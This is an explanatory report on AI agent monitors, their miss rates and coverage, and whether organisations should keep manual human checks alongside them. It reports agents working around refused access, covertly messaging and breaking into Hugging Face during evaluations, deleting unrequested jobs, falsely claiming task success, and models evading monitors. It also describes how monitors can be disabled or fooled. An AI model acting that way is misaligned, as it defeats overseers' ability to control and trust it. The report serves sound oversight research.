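# Manual human checks alongside AI monitors not yet proven reliable in real use

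## What are AI monitors, and what would manual checks alongside them involve?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A session is one run of an agent on a task, including the recorded actions and any recorded reasoning. Organisations that use agents heavily produce far more sessions than their staff could read, so they use automated monitors. A monitor, often itself a language model, reviews an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong.

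In a manual check, a person examines a session and judges it, whether or not the monitor flagged it. Developers and regulators have to decide how much manual checking to continue while nobody yet knows how many bad sessions a monitor misses. The right amount depends partly on how monitors work and what people can measure about them.

### What a monitor reads and what it produces

Some monitors read little more than the record of an agent's actions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has a mode in which a monitor decides whether riskier actions may run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent uses to operate other software. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes the results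 of tool calls because they could contain hostile instructions planted in a web page or file. As a result, if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

Other monitors also read the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that reading this reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour. They warn that the method may be fragile, since changes in training, data or model scale could make the reasoning less informative.

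A few methods examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that monitors without access to activations have structural limitations. Many users cannot get this access. *Rogue AI Agents and the Call for White Box Monitoring*, which promotes its own technique for openly released models, notes that a business using a closed model cannot inspect its activations and must rely on the provider.

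A monitor usually outputs a yes or no, sometimes with a quoted passage as evidence. A flag then goes through several steps before it has any effect. Anthropic described one such process in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors scanned transcripts of internal use, and each flagged about 1% of what it scanned. A second stage filtered out common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of one monitor's flags, and software summarised the rest. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week and reported anything strange on the company's messaging system, where staff decided how much effort to put into investigating. Possible responses included undoing the damage, searching for similar cases and changing how the company trains its models.

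Later stages of this process can drop correct flags. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither flag made it through the later stages, probably because the second stage focused on other kinds of risk. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that companies report what share of test attacks reaches a human reviewer and what share of those the reviewers escalate. The first stage's catch rate alone overstates what the whole pipeline catches if later filters drop correct flags.

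### Review after the fact and blocking before an action

The Mythos Preview monitors reviewed activity after it happened, which GovAI calls offline monitoring. The agent doesn't have to wait, the monitor can review a long stretch of activity at once, and a false alarm takes some time to read but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. However, the action has already happened by the time anyone reads the flag, and Anthropic accepts that this kind of review is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

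A blocking monitor reviews an action before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit inside the project without review, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions wait for the monitor's decision. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in. Fixed rules can also screen actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's description of "policy engines" that compare each proposed action with set rules and then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm.

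Blocking causes delays, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. An organisation can combine a quick check before risky actions with a slower reading of the transcript later.

### Miss rate, false alarm rate and coverage

Every session that a monitor sees falls into one of four groups.

| | Session is truly bad | Session is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags it** | caught | false alarm |
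| **Monitor does not flag it** | missed | correctly passed |

The miss rate is the share of truly bad sessions that the monitor does not flag, or missed ÷ (caught + missed). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it does flag, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas to test 22 language models as monitors. Precision is the share of flags that are right, or caught ÷ (caught + false alarms). It can be calculated from the top row of the table alone, but the miss rate requires both cells of the left-hand column, one of which counts bad sessions that raised no flag.

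Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in most of the models they tested, and Anthropic encountered it when building auto mode. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second, more careful stage cut this to 0.4%, but the monitor then let more of the dangerous actions through.

Coverage is the share of agent activity that the monitor reviews, so the table does not include it. Suppose a monitor reviews 80% of sessions and misses 10% of the bad ones among them. If bad sessions are spread evenly across reviewed and unreviewed sessions, it catches 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them, but they may well not be. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI had reported less than 0.1% of its internal traffic as unmonitored. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during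 cybersecurity evaluations on which OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running.

Coverage is often partial because monitoring costs money. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that real-time classifiers at Anthropic at first added more than 20% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by checking all traffic lightly and running the expensive analysis only on suspicious traffic. Sampling also reduces costs. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview monitor that read both prompts and responses sampled a quarter of the exchanges containing actions from the most common agent set-ups, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. By August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and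 security efforts*.

### Why a good test score does not establish reliability in use

Reliability in use means a monitor's miss rate, false alarm rate and coverage, measured on real traffic where it is deployed. Developers mostly report instead how a monitor did on cases whose answers they already knew.

Misbehaviour is presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in tests such as AutoMonitor-Bench, where it makes up half of the 3,010 cases. Rarity does not by itself change the miss rate, but it lowers the share of flags that are correct. If a monitor misses 10% of bad sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its flags are correct when half the sessions are bad, but only about 8% are when one session in a thousand is bad. An operator who gets too many false alarms may then make the monitor less sensitive, and the miss rate measured in testing would no longer apply.

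Test cases also differ in kind from those in real use. For their hardest category, Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which two experts agreed that the model had gamed its task. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it leaves out the ambiguous cases a working monitor will meet. When Anthropic tried its auto mode monitor on both synthetic and real cases, the monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different kinds of misconduct and 52 is a small number. The 52 also exclude actions that nobody noticed, since each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

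The error can also run in the other direction. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) against treating a 7% miss rate on deliberately hostile test attacks as the rate on real traffic, because those attacks were more malicious than anything it expects its agent to do unprompted. According to GovAI, results on synthetic attacks are informative only to the extent that the attacks resemble real ones.

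Both the agent and its monitoring can change after testing. A developer can replace the agent's model or give it new tools, and the agent can then begin to do things that no earlier test contained. Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool or agent set-up could bring out harmful behaviour it has not seen before. The company also says that it regularly updates its second-stage filters without measuring how this affects what they catch. More training data may not solve this. Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor on up to 153,581 examples, but it improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to those examples.

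The hardest obstacle is that nobody knows whether the monitor was right to pass a session it didn't flag. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything its employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Operators can partly address the problem with a seeded test, in which they plant a known bad case in the stream and check whether it is flagged. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of its pipeline surfaced four. Such a test is closer to real conditions than a benchmark, but it measures misses only among the planted cases, which are limited to what someone thought to plant.

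### An example with 100,000 sessions

In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, an organisation's agents run 100,000 sessions a month. Its monitor checks all of them and flags 1,000. Staff read every flagged session and confirm 50 as bad, but nobody reads the other 99,000.

If the staff judged correctly, the precision of the flags is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. Precision doesn't measure the miss rate, which depends on how many of the 99,000 unflagged sessions are bad. Each row below is consistent with everything the organisation has observed.

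| Bad sessions among the 99,000 | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.95% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.95% |
| 950 | 95% | 0.96% |

The organisation therefore knows its false alarm rate almost exactly but cannot tell how many bad sessions the monitor misses. Tracking the numbers over time does not help much. If staff confirm only 25 bad sessions next month, the agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may have become worse at spotting bad sessions.

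### Forms of manual check

People can enter this process at several points, and they learn different things at each.

A person can approve or block each action before the agent takes it, as a blocking monitor would. Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Approval in advance is the only form of manual check that can stop an irreversible step, but it makes the agent wait. It also produces many requests, and Anthropic found that users approved 93% of them. A person can also approve a whole environment in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic was keeping some high-risk training environments paused until staff had reviewed them by hand.

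The invented organisation already reviews flagged sessions. At an assumed ten minutes a session, reviewing its 1,000 monthly flags takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The work can require expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients, where a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. This kind of review separates true flags from false ones, but it cannot find problem sessions that the monitor didn't flag.

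To find what a monitor missed, somebody has to read sessions it did not flag, and the easiest way to choose them is at random. Anthropic did something close to this while training and evaluating Mythos Preview. Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and they chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They did not see many important misses. Those transcripts came from training and evaluation, so the result does not carry over to agents working inside the company. A random sample can put a limit on the miss rate, but bad sessions may be rare. If the invented organisation has 50 hidden bad sessions, only about one unflagged session in 2,000 is bad, so a small sample will probably contain none.

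Full parallel review means that people examine every session as though there were no monitor. For the invented organisation, this would take nearly 17,000 hours a month, or more than a hundred full-time staff, which would remove most of the reason for having a monitor. Full review is more plausible for a narrow class of work. At Anthropic, for example, people review code alongside an automated reviewer before it enters the company's shared codebases, but they examine the code the agent produced and may never see the session that led to it.

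An interim rule is a requirement that applies until an organisation has shown that its monitor is reliable in use. The policy question is whether such a rule should require organisations to run manual checks alongside their monitors and, if so, which of these forms the checks should take, which sessions they should cover, and what evidence organisations would need before they may reduce them.

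## How reliable are AI monitors known to be in real use?

No AI developer is known to have published a monitor's miss rate across all the real traffic it watches. Developers have published counts of alerts, miss rates on small sets of cases they already knew to be bad, and results from tests of varying realism. This evidence shows that monitors catch real misconduct, including some that staff would probably have overlooked, but the share they miss is still very uncertain. For one product, Claude Code's auto mode, published miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%.

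### Alerts from real traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor it runs on its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads each full session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It then categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity and alerts staff. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unreviewed, mostly from unusual or local set-ups.

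OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were provoking bad behaviour to test the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

The monitor was useful in practice. In one session, an agent was refused access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

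However, the counts don't measure how much the monitor missed. There were no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor failed to detect scheming. OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic and would need more targeted tests to do so. It had run one such test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The monitor scored perfectly, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real deployment in several respects.

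People also saw very little of this traffic. The system shows staff only the sessions that look problematic, and 1,000 alerts among tens of millions of sessions is fewer than one in 10,000. For nearly all the other sessions, the only check was the monitor, which had not flagged them.

OpenAI's strongest evidence about how often its monitor misses bad sessions is that the monitor flagged every case employees reported. GovAI discounts this evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases. If employees came across bad sessions at random and the monitor had flagged all of 100 such reports, its miss rate would very probably be below 3%. But suppose agents produce 40 blatant and 60 subtle bad sessions, the monitor flags all the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones, and employees report 15 of the blatant ones. The monitor would then have flagged every reported case while missing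 60% of the bad sessions.

GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring, and it concluded that outsiders could not assess either system. Anthropic, for instance, had not reported how many test attacks its later filters pass on to a human reviewer. GovAI recommends that companies test their monitoring with realistic attacks and report the review and escalation figures already described, what fraction of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, and how long they take to detect an attack.

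Outsiders could multiply the figures for coverage, review and escalation to estimate a company's detection rate. If a company monitors 95% of its traffic, sends 80% of test attacks to review and escalates 90% of those, it would detect about 68% of similar attacks (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9), assuming attacks are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic. This estimate would still be based only on test attacks. None of the five recommendations includes reading a sample of unflagged real sessions, so ordinary misconduct that nobody thought to imitate in a test would not be counted.

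METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about their monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises the findings and concludes that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that someone could disable or fool them. A METR researcher did so inside Anthropic with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

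METR had more independence than earlier evaluators because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they could withdraw without explanation before approving any disclosure, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. Its conclusion that monitors vary in quality is therefore credible, but readers cannot use it to rank the companies or calculate a miss rate for any of them. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its list of assessments, whose latest entry is dated 22 September 2026, contains no second report.

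### Miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode offers more direct evidence, because its monitor either blocks an action or lets it run. As the previous section described, the monitor let through nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. These were "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Even if the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The false alarm rate of 0.4% is far more precise, because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 real tool calls.

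Much of the 17% comes from the second stage, which Anthropic uses to reduce interruptions. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing version history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These errors are relevant to manual checks because users know what they meant to authorise, while the monitor has to infer it.

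Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial safety improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run without any approvals, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. Few users may be that careful. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, users approved 97% of requests, compared with 93% in its earlier figures. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

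Anthropic published further tests in August, when it was about to make auto mode the default on several plans. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across seen and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore make a monitor miss attacks it used to catch even when the overall miss rate falls, which is a reason to repeat old tests after every change.

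In another test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. Testers who were clicking through requests blocked 13.6% of these commands. The monitor blocked 89% but still missed 11%. The test largely avoided the harder cases found in real sessions, which depended on what the user had authorised.

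Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but the comparison does not measure misses, because it includes only sessions the pipeline had already flagged. Another model graded how harmful the sessions were. Users also choose their mode, so those who approve actions manually may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

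A perfect test score can be due more to the agent than to the monitor. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 720 attempts to hijack agents through hostile instructions planted in the material they read. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even with auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to prevent.

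The least favourable result comes from an outside stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used 128 scenarios built from four routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the user's request was, how much an action could affect and how risky it was. The evaluators judged 142 of the agent's 253 actions risky, and auto mode let through 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions.

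Some of these misses occurred because auto mode does not send every action to the monitor. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached it, and the miss rate among those was 70.3%. These figures imply that the monitor wrongly passed 64 risky actions and never saw the other 51. A better monitor could have caught some of the 64, but only a change in the rules about what it reviews could have reduced the number it never saw.

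The 81% figure also calls for caution. A Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, and reasonable people might disagree about which actions were risky when the request was vague. The tasks were chosen to explore difficult conditions, so they do not show how often those conditions arise in ordinary work.

| Cases used to test auto mode | Number of bad cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
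| Synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening (Apollo Research) | three sets | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (study with paid testers) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Risky actions in maintenance tasks (outside test) | 142 | 81% |

Some of the spread comes from changes to the monitor over the period. But the 5.7% and 17% miss rates come from the same version, so a different choice of cases alone tripled the rate. An organisation cannot rely on one row of this table to predict how auto mode will perform on its own work.

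### Tests of other monitors

Comparisons of many models also show that results depend on the cases tested. AutoMonitor-Bench, the January 2026 benchmark from Yang and colleagues, pairs each example of misconduct with a harmless response to the same task. Its three categories cover breaches of safety rules or permissions, answers skewed by a user's suggestion or another misleading cue, and "specification gaming", in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is assessed. Across the 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

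A single model could catch nearly every problem in one category and miss many in another. DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission breaches but 33% of the cases involving misleading cues. It also wrongly flagged 47% of the harmless cases in the first category and 21% in the second, so its low miss rate on breaches came partly from flagging cases too readily.

Changing the instructions also changed the results. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence for its judgements, its overall miss rate fell from 36% to 25%, but its false alarm rate rose from 32% to 50%. A published miss rate therefore describes one model with one set of instructions, and an operator who rewrites the instructions can't assume it still holds.

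The benchmark is limited as evidence of how monitors perform in real use. Yang and colleagues chose mostly models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, which excludes the strongest models a developer might use to monitor its own agents. The test cases are also answers, pieces of code and reasoning, while a monitor in real use may have to follow an agent through hours of actions. Still, the results vary enough that an organisation takes a risk if it picks a cheap monitor without testing it on its own work.

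*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) examined "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no record of it. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions from a public benchmark, where software checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 sessions that failed, Advani classed 616 as false successes.

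He then compared two ways of finding false successes. One asked an AI model whether the agent had completed its task, and the other used a simple detector that learns which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes. When each method flagged the 10% of sessions it ranked most suspicious, the detector found 72% of false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms, and the strongest AI judge found 13%.

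The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the two methods were tested on sets with different shares of bad sessions. Multiplying the share of sessions flagged by precision gives the share that are both bad and flagged, and dividing that by the catch rate gives the share that are bad. For the detector, 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72 gives about 7% bad sessions. For the judge, whose precision was 58%, 0.10 × 0.58 ÷ 0.13 gives about 45%. The judge's figure fits the study's design, in which the judges worked on a smaller set with roughly equal numbers of false and genuine successes. If 45% of sessions are bad, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of sessions can find only about 22% of the bad ones.

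AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common bad sessions are. It is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector was still clearly better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The best judge scored 0.64, so the judges were not much better than chance.

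Advani traces the judges' weakness to the agents' confident closing messages, which the judges treated as evidence that the work was done. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The result may not hold for newer monitors, since the judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a stronger model does not automatically solve the problem, because a monitor that reads only the transcript may have no way to tell whether a claim in it is true. A person or program can check the claim by looking in the database.

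When Advani trained the simple detector on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the AUROC of one version to between 0.79 and 0.83. Software supplied most of the information needed for those labels in the benchmark, but in many workplaces people would have to supply it by examining sessions. Some manual checking may therefore be necessary just to build a good monitor.

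### Activity the monitor never saw

These miss rates apply only to activity that a monitor reviews, and no monitor reviewed the evaluations behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's March coverage figure was for coding agents in its standard internal deployments. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. The models also lacked the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. A high coverage figure for one type of work therefore gave no assurance about another, which supports GovAI's request for separate figures.

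Other warning systems were running and produced alerts. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and found agents using a software storage service to exchange messages, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and, on 20 July, connected it to the break-in.

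People were therefore partly at fault for how they used the information they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant this was. The agents' recorded reasoning was more revealing than the network alerts. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Anyone who read that session at the time would have had a much clearer reason to stop the evaluation, though a reviewer might not have picked it from the many others.

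OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one. For its retrospective analysis, OpenAI used what the investigation had already uncovered to make its monitor better at finding the types of behaviour involved. Success with that monitor would not show how well it finds kinds of misconduct that nobody has investigated yet.

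Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising misconduct in one session is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. Even a monitor with a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms in ten million harmless sessions, and staff would have to find the one important flag among them. Küsters concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection. That seems too strong, since OpenAI's and METR's accounts both describe monitors catching real misconduct, but he is right that a monitor's test score doesn't measure whether anyone acts on its flags.

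In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it now monitors every session in full, including reasoning, when it develops and uses GPT-6 Astra and similar models internally. It also now monitors outside customers whenever they use Astra with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under its new procedures, staff should pause an activity if nobody can respond quickly enough to a severe alert. Wider monitoring closes the coverage gap in the July case, but it does not show how often the monitor misses problems in the activity it covers.

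### Why the evidence expires

A miss rate is measured for a particular monitor watching a particular agent, and it may not hold if either changes. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. A miss rate measured on Sol's sessions may therefore be too low for Astra's, even if the monitor is unchanged.

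This also makes a lower number of flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's bad sessions but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many correct flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

The number of flags may have fallen mostly because Astra behaves better. OpenAI's other evaluations also found it less likely to break safety and security restrictions, and most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But confirming that Astra behaves better would require separate evidence of how many bad sessions the monitor missed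 for each model.

In an experiment, METR gave agents a hidden second task alongside an ordinary one and asked another model to spot which agents were doing both. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. An organisation that upgrades its agents but keeps an older, cheaper monitor could therefore make its monitoring less reliable.

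Changing the monitor can also invalidate earlier results. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. An operator who tested it only on insecure code would have concluded that the monitor had become almost perfect.

Developers can report when a new model becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI has committed to publishing results on how easy its future frontier reasoning models are to monitor, for as long as monitoring their reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has also added such results to its documentation for several older models. An organisation can use these results to see when its own measurements may be out of date, but not to replace those measurements, because OpenAI's tests don't use the organisation's traffic.

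An organisation may replace its AI agent before it has collected enough data to judge the monitor. OpenAI's March account drew on five months of monitoring, but new models can arrive sooner than that. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, about ten weeks after METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

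## When does an organisation count as relying on a monitor?

A monitor's unknown miss rate matters more to an organisation that has dropped some of its manual checks since adopting the monitor, because a bad session that the monitor misses may then pass without anyone looking at it. If staff still carry out every check they did before, the monitor's misses leave the organisation no worse off. An interim rule needs a way to distinguish between these situations.

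An organisation relies on a monitor when it lets the monitor's output, or a lack of output, replace a check, restriction or delay that would otherwise apply. A proposed working test, which is not an established legal standard, is whether switching the monitor off would require the organisation to add a human check, tighten a restriction, accept a delay or withdraw a safety claim. Losing the alerts would not by itself show reliance.

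Relying on a monitor can be reasonable, and the invented organisation with 100,000 sessions a month can hardly avoid it. But the organisation's safety then depends on the monitor's unknown miss rate.

Some organisations never checked their agents before they had a monitor and would not start if they lost it. Under the test, they don't rely on the monitor, because it hasn't replaced any checks. They are running agents unchecked, apart from some alerts. A rule that applied only to organisations relying on a monitor would miss them, although few organisations would want to tell a customer or regulator that they are willing to run their agents with no checks at all.

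### Five ways to use a monitor

| Use of the monitor | What would have to change without it | Reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts while all earlier checks continue | Nothing | No |
| Ranking cases for reviewers | Nothing, if reviewers promptly read every case; otherwise, the way they choose cases | Sometimes |
| Treating silence as a reason not to look | People would have to check some sessions that nobody reads now | Yes |
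| Letting the monitor alone permit actions | A person would have to approve the actions, or the organisation would have to forbid them | Yes |
| Citing the monitor as a reason to release a model or widen access | The organisation would need other grounds for its decision | Yes, if the decision would not stand without the monitor |

An organisation can go from using a monitor for extra alerts to relying on it without deciding to. Suppose a team used to read 500 sessions a week and now reads 200, because the monitor has raised few alerts and other work seemed more urgent. The team may still describe the monitor as a source of extra alerts, but the monitor has replaced 300 manual checks a week. The fair baseline is the number of checks the team did before it had the monitor.

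When a monitor ranks cases for human review, whether the team is relying on it depends on how far down the list the reviewers get. If they read all 1,000 of a week's cases, the monitor affects only the order, although a dangerous case at the bottom might wait several days. If they have time for only 200, the other 800 go unread because of their rank. If the team never had time for more than 200 and used to pick them at random, the ranking has not replaced any check and has probably improved the selection. But if the team tells others that it reviews its riskiest cases, that claim depends on the monitor.

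The third use is easy to overlook when a person reviews every flag, because a human appears to make every decision. In the invented organisation, staff read all 1,000 flagged sessions each month and none of the other 99,000. If the organisation switched off the monitor, staff would review nothing unless they found another way to choose sessions.

OpenAI's use of a monitor for its internal coding agents, as the company described it in March 2026, counts as reliance because people see only the sessions the monitor flags as suspicious. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's argument that this helps to limit broader human review. This protects staff privacy, which is a good reason to rely on a monitor, because the monitor reads whole conversations that colleagues would otherwise have to read. Having people also read a random sample of unflagged sessions would reduce the reliance only slightly, since they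 would still not read most sessions.

In the fourth use, the monitor's approval replaces a person's, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If a monitor can only block actions and a person still properly examines everything it lets through, the monitor adds a restriction without replacing the human check.

Some arrangements fall between these. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said that recent events had made it more urgent to strengthen its monitoring and other safeguards throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under the new controls, a flagged process stops unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. This is a sensible default for flags because a slow response leads to a halt. But a process that isn't flagged keeps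 running. Whether OpenAI relies on the monitor here depends on whether it would let the same processes run without one.

The fifth use concerns decisions about a whole model. Developers may justify such a decision with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To apply the switch-off test, a reader can delete every statement about the monitor from the safety case. If the remaining argument no longer supports the conclusion, the developer relies on the monitor.

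Decisions often have several reasons behind them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after it created new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more visibility and control. The order of events suggests that monitoring was part of the justification, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have restored access without it. A company could settle this by recording, when it makes such a decision, which safeguards it considers necessary.

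### How US regulators drew the line for glucose sensors

Medical regulators have faced a similar question about glucose monitors. People with diabetes who take insulin need to know their blood glucose level before they choose a dose, and traditionally they prick a finger and test a drop of blood. A continuous glucose monitor instead estimates the level every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "adjunctive" sensors, which complement fingerstick tests, from "non-adjunctive" ones, whose readings users may base treatment on without a confirming test.

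Until December 2016, the Dexcom G5 continuous glucose monitor was approved only for adjunctive use, meaning as a supplement to fingerstick tests. Its manufacturer wanted to change that, partly because sensors had improved. In the presentation *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, FDA reviewer Mullally (2016) compared devices by their average percentage error, which had fallen from 26% in Dexcom's first sensor to 9% in the G5. Fingerstick meters had an error of roughly 5% to 9%.

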